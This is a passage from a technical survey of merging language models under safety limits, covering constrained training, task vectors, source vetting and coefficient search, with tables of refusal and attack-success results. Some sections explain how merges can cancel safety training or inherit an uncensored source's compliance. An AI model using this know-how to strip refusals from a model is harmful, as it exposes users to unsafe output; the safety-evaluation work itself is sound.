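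This constrained problem has the same solution as a weighted score if some policy satisfies the constraint by some margin. This requirement, called Slater's condition, is easy to meet, because a policy that refuses anything doubtful will do. A multiplier λ* then exists for which maximising r + λ*·g, minus the KL term, gives exactly the constrained optimum, a result known as strong duality. The equivalence holds only for the right multiplier. Wachi and colleagues, following earlier work, use the term "scalarisation fallacy" for picking some other fixed value and hoping for the same result. *One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization* (2024) makes the same point in its own derivation.

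Duality also allows training in steps. The best constrained policy satisfies

π*(y|x) ∝ π_r(y|x)·exp(λ*·g(x,y)/β)

where x is now a prompt, y is an answer and π_r is the policy trained for helpfulness alone. So a developer can train for helpfulness first and then train the result for safety, with β/λ* as the cost of moving. In theory the reverse order gives the same policy.

Nobody knows λ* in advance, and searching for it means training repeatedly and judging noisy text. The variant P-SACPO replaces that search with a merge. Wachi and colleagues take the model trained only for helpfulness, which corresponds to λ = 0, and a second model trained further for safety with a deliberately large λ. They average the two models' weights in the proportion 1−q to q and vary q. A merge takes minutes, whereas a new training run took them about an hour.

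They tested this on a reproduction of Alpaca-7B, an early chat model, using more than 30,000 expert comparisons of answers. GPT-4 compared each trained model's answers with those of the starting model, so a win rate of 50% means no change. The baselines were Safe RLHF, an earlier constrained method, and plain merges of a model trained only for helpfulness with one trained only for safety, at three mixing ratios.

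| Model | Helpfulness win rate | Harmlessness win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Trained for helpfulness only | 79.2% | 49.0% |
| Trained for safety only | 60.5% | 81.1% |
| Safe RLHF | 59.6% | 69.2% |
| SACPO, β/λ = 0.1 | 73.1% | 57.2% |
| SACPO, β/λ = 0.05 | 72.2% | 69.7% |
| SACPO, β/λ = 0.025 | 68.5% | 80.5% |
| SACPO, β/λ = 0.01 | 62.7% | 79.3% |
| P-SACPO, q = 0.25 | 79.8% | 54.5% |
| P-SACPO, q = 0.5 | 78.7% | 65.1% |
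| P-SACPO, q = 0.75 | 76.4% | 76.8% |
| Plain merge, most helpful | 81.6% | 58.8% |
| Plain merge, intermediate | 75.9% | 61.7% |
| Plain merge, most harmless | 69.4% | 69.0% |

If harmlessness must be at least 75%, the best model in the table is the P-SACPO merge with q = 0.75. Compared with the model trained for helpfulness alone, it scores less than three points lower on helpfulness and almost 28 points higher on harmlessness. If the minimum is 80%, no merge qualifies, and the best choice is SACPO with β/λ = 0.025. The SACPO rows also support the complaint that setting a coefficient does not guarantee a particular level of harmlessness. Lowering β/λ from 0.025 to 0.01 puts more emphasis on safety, but the win rates for both helpfulness and harmlessness fell.

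The three P-SACPO merges lie beyond the straight line between their two parent models, so a weighted score could have selected any of them. This isn't true of the plain merges. A developer would need a weight above 0.66 on harmlessness to prefer the intermediate plain merge to the most helpful one, but a weight below 0.44 to prefer it to the model trained only for safety. No weight meets both conditions, but requiring at least 60% harmlessness selects the intermediate merge from that family. That merge falls about three points short of the line between the other two models, and the safety test had 83 prompts, so the shortfall may not be real. It does show that the problem can appear in ordinary merging data.

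SACPO's duality result doesn't rule out such dents among merged models, because it covers all possible policies and merging reaches very few of them. The full set has no dents, because choosing at random between two policies is itself a policy. For example, a system could send each request to the imaginary merge A with 60% probability and to C with 40%. On average, it would refuse 75% of jailbreaks and score 60 on helpfulness, better than B's 50. Averaging the weights of A and C instead produces a third model, which may behave nothing like a mixture of their answers.

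The wider theory of constrained training relies on similar mixtures. The guarantee in *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) applies to a policy drawn at random from those produced during training. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) aims to provide a guarantee for the last policy alone. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (2019) shows that duality still holds approximately when a policy has enough adjustable parameters, as a large network may have. A merge can have as few as one adjustable number, q, and nothing guarantees that any value of q meets the limit, or that the best feasible q also maximises some weighted score.

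### The case for weighted scores

A developer who uses a weighted score can always choose the merge that scores highest. Under hard constraints, the developer may run every test and find that no merge passes, and the pass/fail results don't show which one came closest.

Weights can also express degrees of preference. Under a hard constraint that a merge must refuse at least 80% of jailbreaks, one that refuses 81% is as good as one that refuses 99%, and one that refuses 79.9% is ruled out, though few people think about safety that way. Ramirez and colleagues, who favour constraints, accept that penalties are better for soft preferences and for quantities with no clear threshold.

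Cut-offs can be arbitrary, and small changes to them can have large effects. Linear averaging and SLERP passed both 80% limits on the Gemma results by 0.5 to 1.2 points. If the limit on refused jailbreaks were 82%, no model would pass. Nothing in the study suggests that 80% is a better limit than 82%.

People who treat safety as a condition of release reply that a merge that fails the safety limit is not a candidate and should not be ranked against the others. Wachi and colleagues write that a model likely to produce toxic or biased answers cannot be deployed, however helpful it is. Huang and colleagues write that even a marginal loss of harmlessness can be unacceptable when a user asks about self-harm. On this view, finding that no merge passes is useful, because the developer then knows not to release one. A weighted score would still have ranked one merge first, and on the Gemma results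 that merge refused 0.8% of jailbreaks.

Weights are no less arbitrary than cut-offs. On the Gemma results, changing the weights from 1:1:1 to 1:2:2 changed the winner from the grading model to the linear merge. It is also much harder for a regulator or a customer to say what is wrong with a weight of 0.4 than with a limit of 80%.

The reply is convincing for failures that would block a release, such as help with weapons, but much less so for matters of degree, such as how often a model refuses a borderline question about medication. Most merges involve both, so a developer can set limits on the failures that would block a release and use a weighted score to choose among the merges that pass. In the Gemma results with two limits, only linear averaging and SLERP pass, and they differ by at most half a point.

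## Choosing and checking the source models

After choosing the limits, a developer can rule out many bad merges before making any. The easiest checks need only the source models' documentation and configuration files, and the most demanding need a handful of trial merges.

### The same starting point

Models with the same architecture may still be incompatible. He, Zeng and colleagues (2025) point out in *MergeBench*, a benchmark for merging language models, that two models from the same family may fail to merge because their tokenizers differ. A tokenizer cuts text into tokens and gives each one a number. If two models number their tokens differently, averaging the weights tied to token 5,000 mixes two unrelated tokens. *MergeBench* cites CodeLlama and Llama-2-Chat, which both descend from Llama 2 but perform much worse when merged. Training for long documents can also make models incompatible,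 because it often changes how they encode the position of each token.

The source models must also share a chat template, the set of markers that separates the user's messages from the model's. *Model Merging and Safety Alignment* (Hammoud, Michieli and colleagues, 2024) lists this among the requirements of its method.

A less obvious problem is that developers often release a model in two versions: a pretrained one that has only learned to predict text, and a chat version with safety training on top. Let s be the change that turned the pretrained weights θ_pre into the chat weights. Suppose somebody trained an expert from the pretrained version, changing its weights by a. If a developer now uses the chat version as the base for the merge, the expert's task vector is

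(θ_pre + a) − (θ_pre + s) = a − s

Adding this vector to the chat model adds the skill and subtracts safety training. With two such experts, a and b, and coefficients of one half each, the merge is

θ_pre + s + ½(a − s) + ½(b − s) = θ_pre + ½a + ½b

and none of the safety training is left. Measuring every task vector from the pretrained model avoids this trap, because s then becomes a task vector with its own coefficient. So the developer needs to know which version each source started from, and a model's name doesn't always tell.

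### Where a source comes from

He and colleagues found that public models vary widely in quality, training method and documentation, and that checking them automatically is hard. They trained 40 specialised models of their own instead. *Model Merging Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) merged public models as part of a study of how prediction error falls as more sources are added. Judging by the names, its 8-billion-parameter pool mixed versions of Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 and included a model called Llama-3-LewdPlay-8B-evo. That model may do no harm in a study of prediction error, but it would be a strange choice for a merge with a limit on refusals.

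Each source model's documentation should give the exact starting model, the training data and any step that removed refusals. Some public models are "uncensored", meaning someone trained or edited them to stop refusing, but not all of them carry that label. A source model can also be built to look safe on its own but harm the merged model, so its origin matters even if it passes every test.

### Testing each source alone

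The same tests should be run on each source model and on the merged model, with the same prompts, judge and chat template. A mathematics model, for example, should be tested for refusals, over-refusal, jailbreaks and false statements as well as for mathematical ability. The results show which behaviours are present in the pool and which sources lack them.

Hammoud and colleagues believed they were the first to evaluate the safety of merged models. They used five public models, two of which were general chat models, Mistral-7B-Instruct and Llama 3 8B Instruct. The other three were experts: MAmmoTH2-7B in science and engineering, WizardMath-7B in mathematics and OpenBioLLM-8B in biology. Every model answered 1,733 unsafe prompts from the BeaverTails collection, and a classifier model, Llama Guard 2, labelled the answers safe or unsafe.

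They merged each chat model with an expert using TIES, DARE-TIES and SLERP, and set the coefficients in several ways. Grid search tried many settings and kept the merge with the highest accuracy in the expert's subject. EvoMM, an evolutionary search, used example questions from that subject, and their own version of it added safety examples. They also tested LM-Cocktail with and without safety examples. LM-Cocktail averages the sources' weights, favouring the sources that do best on the examples.

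| Model or merge | Mistral + MAmmoTH2: safe answers | Science accuracy | Llama 3 + OpenBioLLM: safe answers | Biology accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat model alone | 91.5% | 49.6% | 97.9% | 68.9% |
| Expert alone | 64.8% | 53.1% | 48.3% | 71.8% |
| TIES, grid search | 72.7% | 53.7% | 89.3% | 74.1% |
| TIES, EvoMM, subject examples | 61.6% | 52.0% | 79.8% | 73.2% |
| TIES, EvoMM, subject and safety examples | 78.1% | 54.2% | 96.0% | 73.6% |
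| DARE-TIES, grid search | 72.9% | 53.3% | 89.3% | 74.1% |
| DARE-TIES, EvoMM, subject examples | 60.6% | 51.7% | 80.1% | 73.8% |
| DARE-TIES, EvoMM, subject and safety examples | 78.3% | 54.0% | 96.1% | 73.8% |
| SLERP, grid search | 75.1% | 53.7% | 82.3% | 74.1% |
| SLERP, EvoMM, subject examples | 71.9% | 52.9% | 86.0% | 74.2% |
| SLERP, EvoMM, subject and safety examples | 77.6% | 54.0% | 90.7% | 74.2% |
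| LM-Cocktail, subject examples | 72.5% | 53.3% | 92.6% | 74.1% |
| LM-Cocktail, subject and safety examples | 74.4% | 53.2% | 94.1% | 74.0% |

Every merged model gave fewer safe answers than the chat model used to make it. The less safe of the two experts reduced safety less, despite the paper's subtitle, "One Bad Model Spoils the Bunch". OpenBioLLM alone answered safely only 48.3% of the time, but its merges did so between 79.8% and 96.1% of the time. MAmmoTH2 was safer alone, but its merges answered safely between 60.6% and 78.3% of the time.

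A merge can also be less safe than any of its sources. With TIES and DARE-TIES, searching on subject examples alone produced Mistral merges that were less safe than MAmmoTH2. The effect was much larger when Hammoud and colleagues merged Mistral, WizardMath and MAmmoTH2, which alone answered safely 91.6%, 80.0% and 65.0% of the time. The same kind of search produced merges that scored 49.1% with TIES and 48.3% with DARE-TIES. The researchers used the chat model as the base, so if the two experts started from a pretrained version, the subtraction described above could explain part of the loss. When the search included safety examples, the scores rose to 76.6% and 81.1%.

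To make those safety examples, Hammoud and colleagues had an uncensored model write harmful questions, since a safe model might refuse to. They put each question to all the sources, used Llama Guard 2 to find the refusals and kept one at random. If no source refused, they dropped the question. The experts wrote and answered questions in their own subjects. The search then maximised

L_safety + α·L_subject

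where each L measures how probable the merged model finds the recorded answers. They used 1,000 examples of each kind and set α to 0.3.

This is a weighted score, so setting α does not guarantee a particular level of safety. Under TIES, the same α gave about 96% safe answers with Llama 3 and 78% with Mistral. If a developer had required 90% safe answers, five of the eleven Llama merges in the table would have passed, but none of the Mistral merges would have. Raising α from 0.3 to 1 in the Llama pool cut safe answers from 96.0% to 88.9% without improving accuracy in biology.

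Some of the loss in safety came from the data used in the search. When Hammoud and colleagues replaced the generated biology questions with real ones, the share of safe answers from the TIES merge found without safety examples rose from 79.8% to 89.7%. The share from the safety-aware merge hardly changed.

The remedy needs at least one source model that already refuses well, because it takes its refusals from the sources. Hammoud and colleagues therefore recommend testing every source before merging. Their tests did not cover jailbreaks or over-refusal.

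### How far one unsafe source spoils a merge

In Hammoud and colleagues' experiments, every pool of source models contained at least one that gave unsafe answers to at least 35% of the prompts. Later papers sometimes overstate the result. *AlignMerge*, for example, cites it as showing that merges can become highly misaligned even when every source is safe alone.

*When Skills Meet Safety* gives a cleaner comparison by merging each of three chat models with either an ordinary mathematics source or an uncensored one. It uses four merge methods and five coefficients, for a total of 120 merges. It tests them on the same 400 harmful prompts from HarmBench and counts an attack as successful only if two judge models agree.

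The uncensored source raised the attack success rate of Qwen2.5-7B from 20% to as much as 61%, and that of Llama 3.1 8B from 17% to 54%. The mathematics source lowered both, to 9% and 7% at best, although the paper attributes most of this improvement to errors in judging copyright prompts. Mistral-7B started at 48% and got worse with either source, ending between 51% and 65%. The four methods gave results within 3.5 percentage points of each other, so changing the source mattered far more than changing the method. The choice of chat model also mattered. Mistral lost more safety than Llama in Hammoud and colleagues' experiments too, though those used a different version of Mistral and different experts.

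An unsafe source need not ruin a merge. Zamir, Hamidouche and colleagues (2026), in *BYOL*, adapted Google's Gemma 3 to Chichewa, a language of Malawi, and to Māori. They trained the pretrained version on text and instructions in each language, which produced experts that did well in the language but had lost much of the chat version's safety. They then merged each expert with the chat version:

θ_merged = θ_pre + α(θ_chat − θ_pre) + β(θ_language − θ_pre)

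For Chichewa, they used α = 0.4 and β = 0.6, which gave the best average accuracy across English and Chichewa. They did not use safety tests to choose these values.

| English safety test | Gemma 3 chat | Chichewa expert | Merge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social bias (BBQ), 4B, higher is better | 59.3 | 48.7 | 54.3 |
| Toxicity (ToxiGen), 4B, higher is better | 81.5 | 42.5 | 77.6 |
| Toxicity (RealToxicityPrompts), 4B, lower is better | 0.35 | 4.79 | 1.44 |
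| Social bias (BBQ), 12B, higher is better | 67.4 | 54.4 | 70.6 |
| Toxicity (ToxiGen), 12B, higher is better | 86.2 | 60.6 | 86.5 |
| Toxicity (RealToxicityPrompts), 12B, lower is better | 0.21 | 4.26 | 0.85 |

The 12-billion-parameter merge matched or beat the chat version on two of the tests, even though the unsafe expert supplied more than half of its weights. The Māori merges did about as well. However, the last row of the table shows that toxicity on RealToxicityPrompts was about four times as high as before the merge, which matters to a developer with a relative limit. These tests measure bias and toxic language in English, not refusals or jailbreaks. Zamir and colleagues warn that merging is unlikely to guarantee safety in other languages, where people can get around English safety training by translating a harmful request.

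The language experts lacked the chat version's safety training, but they had not been trained to comply with harmful requests. This may have made them easier to merge than an uncensored model, whose task vector works directly against the safety training.

*Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) reports a worse result with the same 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model. Merging the chat version with its pretrained version lowered its ToxiGen score to roughly the pretrained level, and the same happened with Qwen2.5-7B. The two papers may have scored ToxiGen differently, which would make their numbers hard to compare. Scores on WMDP, a test of hazardous knowledge, stayed roughly flat. The paper argues that such a merge is always at least as safe as the pretrained model, which anyone can already download, but the arithmetic of merging doesn't guarantee this, and Hammoud and colleagues'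 search found merges less safe than either source.

### Comparing the sizes and angles of task vectors

A source's own safety score therefore says little about how much it will affect the merge. The length of its task vector says more. The length is the square root of the sum of the squared entries, and the angle between two task vectors comes from their cosine similarity:

cos(τ_A, τ_B) = (τ_A · τ_B) / (‖τ_A‖·‖τ_B‖)

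The earlier toy vectors, (8, 1, −6, 2) and (2, −4, 4, 1), have lengths of 10.2 and 6.1. Their dot product is 16 − 4 − 24 + 2 = −10, so their cosine is −0.16 and they slightly oppose each other. Real task vectors are often nearly perpendicular to each other, but this did not protect the shorter one in the Gemma merges.

Yoshida, Naraki and colleagues (2025), in *DisTaC*, prove why length matters in this case. Take two task vectors at right angles, let δ be the length of the shorter divided by the length of the longer, and add them. Then

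cos(sum, longer) = 1/√(1 + δ²) and cos(sum, shorter) = δ/√(1 + δ²)

As δ shrinks, the sum points almost entirely along the longer vector.

Suppose a safety source has the task vector (1, 0) and a mathematics source has (0, 5). Their sum is (1, 5), with a length of √26, or about 5.1. Its cosine with the mathematics vector is 5/5.1 = 0.98, an angle of 11 degrees, and its cosine with the safety vector is 1/5.1 = 0.20, an angle of 79 degrees.

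The sum still contains the whole safety vector, so its direction alone doesn't prove that safety is lost. But a change five times as long may push the model too far from its base, and the developer will then lower the coefficients. Setting both to 0.2 gives (0.2, 1), which leaves the safety change at a fifth of its original length and the mathematics change as long as the original safety vector. Shrinking only the mathematics vector to length 1 instead gives (1, 1), at 45 degrees to each source.

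Ordinary training choices produce gaps of this size. Yoshida and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP, an image-recognition model, on eight tasks. Raising the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights, from 0.00001 to 0.0001 made the task vectors five to seven times as long. They then merged eight models, with only one trained at the higher rate, and repeated this for each task in turn. Every method did worse when they measured the merged model's accuracy as a share of what each source had achieved alone. They reported a loss of up to 14%, but their results table shows larger falls for some methods: TIES dropped from 82.0% to 66.4%, and the newer WUDI-Merging from 93.9% to 52.6%.

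The correction, DisTaC, first shrinks the long task vector to the average length of the others. This may reduce the source model's skill, so DisTaC then restores any lost skill by distillation, training the shrunken model to reproduce the original model's outputs. A penalty during training keeps the vector from growing back. The procedure needs example inputs but no correct answers, and 500 training steps were enough. With this correction, TIES recovered to 81.0% and WUDI-Merging to 93.2%.

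Yoshida and colleagues recommend shrinking the long task vector rather than stretching the short ones. The models usually kept their accuracy when they scaled a task vector down, but at three times its original length, every model did worse than CLIP without fine-tuning.

They also found that source models with less confident predictions merge badly, even when they are well calibrated, meaning their confidence matches how often they are right. They suggest merging overconfident models and correcting the confidence afterwards. A developer with a limit on false statements would have to make that correction before testing the merged model.

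All of these experiments involved classification, mostly of images, so the numbers may not carry over to refusals in a chat model. To use DisTaC on a source that refuses, a developer would presumably need example inputs that include both harmful requests and harmless ones that resemble them. Otherwise the distillation could restore the skill but leave the refusals weakened. A task vector's length also doesn't show what the vector does. *When Skills Meet Safety* adds a check of how much each task vector overlaps with a safety subspace, a small set of directions in weight space estimated to carry refusals.

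### Finding the source that does the damage

Trial merges directly test a combination of source models. Besides the public models, Wang and colleagues tested five experts for each of three base models, one each for mathematics, code, instruction following, languages and safety. They merged the experts in every combination, using task arithmetic with equal coefficients, and measured attack success on HarmBench.

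Only the safety expert's label in the paper matches its results. The paper lists expert 1 as mathematics, 2 as code, 3 as languages, 4 as safety and 5 as instruction following. On Llama 3.1 8B, expert 2 solved 83.5% of GSM8K's arithmetic problems, more than twice as many as any other expert, while expert 1 was best at code and expert 3 at following instructions. The table below labels the experts by their scores, which leaves languages for expert 5.

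| Attack success rate | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.2 3B | Gemma 2 2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety expert (4) alone | 18.4% | 10.9% | – |
| Safety + expert 1 (probably code) | 13.8% | 51.3% | 11.6% |
| Safety + expert 2 (probably mathematics) | 45.9% | 63.1% | 17.5% |
| Safety + expert 3 (probably instructions) | 16.3% | 37.5% | 15.9% |
| Safety + expert 5 (probably languages) | 24.4% | 51.3% | 13.4% |
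| All five | 57.2% | 64.4% | 12.8% |
| All except expert 1 | 51.3% | 59.7% | 13.7% |
| All except expert 2 | 25.6% | 59.7% | 9.7% |
| All except expert 3 | 53.8% | 68.8% | 14.4% |
| All except safety (4) | 66.3% | 66.6% | 16.6% |
| All except expert 5 | 52.8% | 59.4% | 12.5% |

On Llama 3.1 8B, the partner made the difference between 13.8% and 45.9%. Testing the experts alone would not have predicted which partner was dangerous. Expert 1 complied with 66.9% of harmful requests, more than any other expert, and yet it was the safest partner. Expert 2 complied with 63.4%. (The published rates are all multiples of 1/320, which suggests 320 test prompts. With so few, the improvement from 18.4% to 13.8% could be chance, but the rise to 45.9% could not.)

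The lower half of the table shows the results of a leave-one-out test. The developer merges all the sources, then repeats the merge with one source left out each time to find which omission changes the result most. With five sources, this takes five extra merges and no training. On Llama 3.1 8B, leaving out expert 2 cut attack success from 57.2% to 25.6%, while leaving out any other expert except the safety expert cut it by only three to six points. The same test on WildGuard, a second set of harmful prompts, also implicated expert 2.

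Even those small improvements may come mostly from the safety expert's larger share of the merge, and not from removing the other expert. In an equal merge, going from five sources to four raises the safety expert's share of the total coefficient from a fifth to a quarter. A developer can separate the two effects by leaving the remaining coefficients unchanged when removing an expert.

The results differed on the other base models. On Llama 3.2 3B, attack success stayed at or above 59% whichever source was left out, so a leave-one-out test alone would not have identified any source as responsible. But merging the safety expert with any one other source raised its attack success rate from 10.9% to at least 37.5%. When several sources each do enough damage, removing one changes little, and the developer has to strengthen the safety source or merge fewer of the others. On Gemma 2 2B, attack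 success stayed below 20% in every merge, even without the safety expert, probably because the models were already good at refusing before the safety training. Most of the differences between the Gemma merges are small enough to be chance.

Changing the merge method might also change which source model causes the problem. Wang and colleagues also used TIES on Llama 3.1 8B, but their table for it has misplaced columns and repeats scores across different merges, so it can't show whether this happens. A developer should run the leave-one-out test with the method intended for the final merge.

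A developer who finds the harmful source may still want to keep it. Removing expert 2 from the Llama 3.1 8B merge cut the share of GSM8K problems it solved from 67.9% to 46.8%. Expert 2 did most of the damage to safety, but it also contributed most of the mathematical skill. It may have had both effects because its task vector is unusually long, which the developer can check in minutes. If it is, the developer can shrink the vector and repeat the test, which may preserve more of the skill than leaving the expert out.

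## Searching for merge coefficients that satisfy the constraints

After choosing the source models, the developer has to set the merge coefficients. Computing a merge with new coefficients takes minutes, but checking whether it meets every limit takes a full round of tests. The time and compute a search takes therefore depend mostly on how many merges the developer has to test, which depends on how smoothly the model's behaviour changes with the coefficients.

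### How safety changes along the path between models

Every point on the straight line between two models' weights is a linear merge of the two. In *Navigating the Safety Landscape*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024) found that refusals don't change steadily as the weights move away from those of four open chat models (Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Vicuna 7B). A developer who tests only the two ends and the middle of a merge line therefore may not be able to estimate refusals at the other points.

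Peng and colleagues changed each model's weights in random directions and measured the size of the change relative to the weights, so a change of 0.5 was half as large as the weights. After each change, they gave the model 80 harmful requests and searched its answers for refusal phrases. Small changes barely affected the attack success rate. Once the changes passed a certain size, refusals collapsed in what looked like a single step, while general capability declined gradually. They call the flat region around a chat model its "safety basin". Models outside it still wrote fluent text, so a fluency check would have missed the collapse.

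Basins differ in size even when the models refuse equally well. On a larger set of 520 harmful requests, all four unchanged models had attack success rates of 2.5% or less. But when Peng and colleagues averaged each model's safety over its changed copies, Llama 3 scored highest, followed by Llama 2, Mistral and Vicuna. Models with a higher average also stayed safer after fine-tuning. This order fits the merging experiments in which Mistral lost more safety than Llama, though those experiments did not measure basins.

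A sudden drop in refusals causes trouble for a search that maximises helpfulness subject to a minimum refusal rate. Suppose a merge refuses 95% of harmful requests until the mathematics source's coefficient reaches 0.6 and only 40% beyond that, while its mathematics keeps improving. If the minimum is 80%, the best feasible merge has a coefficient right at 0.6. Any later change to the weights, such as rounding them to save memory, could then push its refusal rate below the minimum.

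A coarse grid also may not show where the edge is. If the developer tests coefficients of 0.5 and 0.75 and gets 95% and 40%, the drop could be anywhere in between. A straight line through the two results predicts 84% at 0.55. If the result instead falls abruptly to 40% at 0.52, that prediction is 44 points too high.

Unlike the random changes that Peng and colleagues averaged over, merging moves a model in a particular direction, and not very far. *MAP* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a paper on searching for coefficients, compared eight task vectors with the weights of the image model they came from. Added up over all parameters, the changes were between 1% and 2% of the size of the original weights, while Peng and colleagues' random changes ran up to half the size of the weights. Judged by distance alone, a merge should rarely leave the basin. But Peng and colleagues also cite earlier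 work in which fine-tuning on ten harmful examples broke Llama 2's refusals. So little training presumably moved the weights only slightly, which suggests that the direction of a change probably matters more than its size.

Safety does not always change abruptly along the path between two models. In the P-SACPO merges, the harmlessness win rate rose gradually with the safer model's share of the weights, although a win rate compares the quality of answers and may smooth out a sudden change in refusals. A developer can't know whether a new pair of models will show a gradual or a sudden change without testing several points between them.

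Peng and colleagues found that jailbreak prompts optimised against a particular model often stopped working after small changes to its weights. Merging also changes the weights, so old jailbreaks written for a source model may make any merge look more robust than it is. Optimising new attacks against every candidate would take a lot of compute, so a search will usually have to rely on fixed prompts, leave a margin for error, and save adaptive attacks for the last few merges.

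### Command A: a search by hand

Cohere's *Command A* (2025) describes how the company merged experts into a 111-billion-parameter model for business use in two rounds. Cohere first fine-tuned six copies of a model that could follow general instructions, making them experts in code, mathematics, safety, languages, long documents and answering from retrieved documents, and merged them. It then trained six new experts from the merged model, using preference comparisons and other scores of the answers, and merged those too.

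Both merges were linear, with hand-chosen coefficients that added up to 1. When a merge did badly in one area, the team raised the coefficient of that area's expert. They also tried small changes to each coefficient of the best merge so far. SLERP and task vectors gave no significant improvement over linear merging.

Raising an expert's coefficient usually improved the model in that expert's area. It also meant lowering the other experts' coefficients, and the resulting damage in their areas was much less predictable. This damage matters most to a developer with hard limits, because raising the coding expert's coefficient could break a limit on refusals.

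Cohere used about 500 metrics to inform the final model and says that evaluation, rather than merging, is the bottleneck. For example, raising each of six coefficients once and lowering each once produces 12 merges, and evaluating all of them on 500 metrics takes 6,000 measurements for one round of small changes.

Much of the work went into changing the experts themselves. The team used leave-one-out merges to find "collisions", where one expert damaged the others. Small differences in style or formatting between the experts' training data could cause a collision, so the team added a little data from the other areas to each expert's training. They concluded that keeping the experts consistent mattered more than making each one as strong as possible. In mathematics, the models with the best reasoning scores sometimes made the combined merge worse.

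The merged models then scored 1.8% lower than the experts on average, and most metrics stayed within 2.5% of the best expert's score. Code scores fell the most. Even large changes to the coefficients changed scores in an area by only 2% to 3%, and very few merges failed catastrophically at anything. Peng and colleagues found wider safety basins in larger models, so this stability may be partly due to the model's size, and developers merging 7-billion-parameter models can't assume they will get it.

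Cohere trained the safety expert to avoid both harmful answers and needless refusals. It split the data into requests the model should refuse and requests it should answer, including factual questions about sensitive topics and harmless requests worded like harmful ones. Ordinary fine-tuning made the model safe more efficiently, but preference training was crucial for limiting over-refusal. The preference stage therefore combined fine-tuning on the safety data with preference training on pairs of more and less helpful answers, giving the two equal weight.

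After the second merge, the team ran a last round of training called "polishing". They generated four answers to each prompt, fine-tuned the model on the one a reward model rated highest, and then alternated between two kinds of preference training until human ratings stopped improving. Polishing repaired scores that merging had lowered. In human evaluations, it also raised the model's win rate against GPT-4o from 43.2% to 50.4% on general prompts and from 30.0% to 46.8% on code.

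| | Command A | Previous model (Command R+ Refresh) |
|---|---|---|
| Safe answers, overall | 70.4% | 30.2% |
| Violence and hate | 89.7% | 47.3% |
| Child sexual exploitation | 87.5% | 45.9% |
| Misinformation | 67.9% | 42.3% |
| Sexual content | 63.1% | 5.1% |
| Self-harm | 61.2% | 21.9% |
| Over-refusal on XSTest | 1.1% | 4.8% |
| Over-refusal on Cohere's own test | 7.1% | 5.3% |

These scores are for the polished model, so they don't isolate the effect of merging on safety or over-refusal. Cohere reports that polishing improved the model's ability to answer safely and helpfully more than any other step. Command A would meet a minimum of 70% safe answers across all categories combined, but would fall short of it on misinformation, sexual content and self-harm.

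### Letting an algorithm choose the next merge

An evolutionary search starts with a population of random coefficient sets. It merges the models using each set, tests the results, keeps the best sets, and creates new ones by mixing and slightly altering them. It repeats this for many generations. The method requires no assumption about how behaviour depends on the coefficients, but it requires many tests. Mencattini, Minut and colleagues (2025) estimate in *MERGE³* that one earlier search, with 1,000 trial merges, would take over a month on a single consumer graphics card.

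MERGE³ makes each test about 50 times cheaper. It asks each candidate only a small random sample of the questions, as little as 2% of them, and predicts the other answers with item response theory, a statistical method from exam design. In that theory, the probability that model m answers question i correctly is

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−αᵢ·γₘ + βᵢ))

where γₘ describes the model's abilities, αᵢ the abilities the question calls for, and βᵢ its difficulty. The source models answer every question once, which fixes their abilities. Mencattini and colleagues then assume that a merge's abilities are a weighted mixture of its sources' abilities, and they estimate the weights from the sample. For example, take a question with α = 1 and β = 0.5, and two sources with abilities of 2 and 0. Their chances of answering correctly are 82% and 38%. A half-and-half mixture has an ability of 1 and a chance of 62%.

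The search worked well for skills. Mencattini and colleagues merged an English mathematics model with versions of Mistral 7B for other languages, and the merged models beat both sources by 10 to 20 percentage points on mathematics problems in those languages. Merges that used standard settings instead of searched ones often did worse than their sources. On Japanese mathematics, though, MERGE³ did not do as well as the earlier search that had used every question.

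Using MERGE³ to estimate whether a merge meets a safety limit would be much riskier than using it to estimate helpfulness. The method assumes that a merged model's abilities are a simple mixture of its sources' abilities, and Mencattini and colleagues acknowledge that merging can cause damage this assumption misses. They defend the assumption because they care only about merges that improve on their sources, but a constrained search also has to recognise merges that get worse. The small sample is another problem, since 2% of 400 harmful requests is only 8 requests. A developer could still use MERGE³ for the helpfulness score and run the safety tests in full.

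Li and colleagues reduce the number of tests instead. MAP merges and tests a few dozen randomly chosen coefficient sets, then fits a quadratic function to each measure:

M(c) ≈ e + b·c + ½·cᵀAc

Here c is the list of coefficients, and e, b and A are numbers that ordinary least squares can find. The quadratic is a surrogate, meaning a quick approximation of a slow test. It has 6 numbers to estimate with two coefficients and 45 with eight. An evolutionary algorithm then searches the surrogates for the Pareto front, which takes almost no computing because no models are merged or tested.

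With two image-recognition tasks, 30 tested merges produced a Pareto front about as good as a direct search that tested 200. With eight tasks, 250 tested merges did better than a direct search that tested 1,000. The fitted quadratics explained about 95% of the variation in scores with two tasks and 87% with eight.

MAP assumes that scores change smoothly with the coefficients, so a safety cliff could make its predictions badly wrong. In the earlier example, a merge refuses 95% of harmful requests up to a coefficient of 0.6 and 40% beyond it. A quadratic through the results at 0, 0.5 and 1 predicts 80% at 0.7, double the true rate. More test points would help, but no quadratic can reproduce such a sudden drop. Every merge chosen using a surrogate therefore needs a real test before anyone accepts it.

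Chen and Kwok (2024), in *Pareto Merging*, produce a whole family of merges in one optimisation. The user supplies a list of preferences γ₁, γ₂ and so on, which add up to 1, and the model's weights become

θ(γ) = θ₀ + λ₁·τ₁ + … + λₙ·τₙ + γ₁·M₁ + … + γₙ·Mₙ

The merged model combines an ordinary merge with small learned corrections, M, each of which favours one source model. The corrections share most of their parameters, and on a small image model they added only about 0.5% to the parameter count. At each optimisation step, the algorithm draws random preferences and adjusts the corrections to suit them, using a smooth form of Chebyshev scalarisation instead of a weighted sum. Afterwards, a user can change the balance between source models without another search.

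The optimisation doesn't measure any quantity that a safety limit constrains. Chen and Kwok minimise the distance between the merge and scaled versions of its sources when they have no data, and the entropy of the predictions when they have unlabelled data. Minimising entropy rewards confidence, but a chat model can be confident while complying with a harmful request. A preference of 0.7 for the safety source doesn't guarantee any particular refusal rate either, so the developer would have to test the available settings and block those that break a limit.

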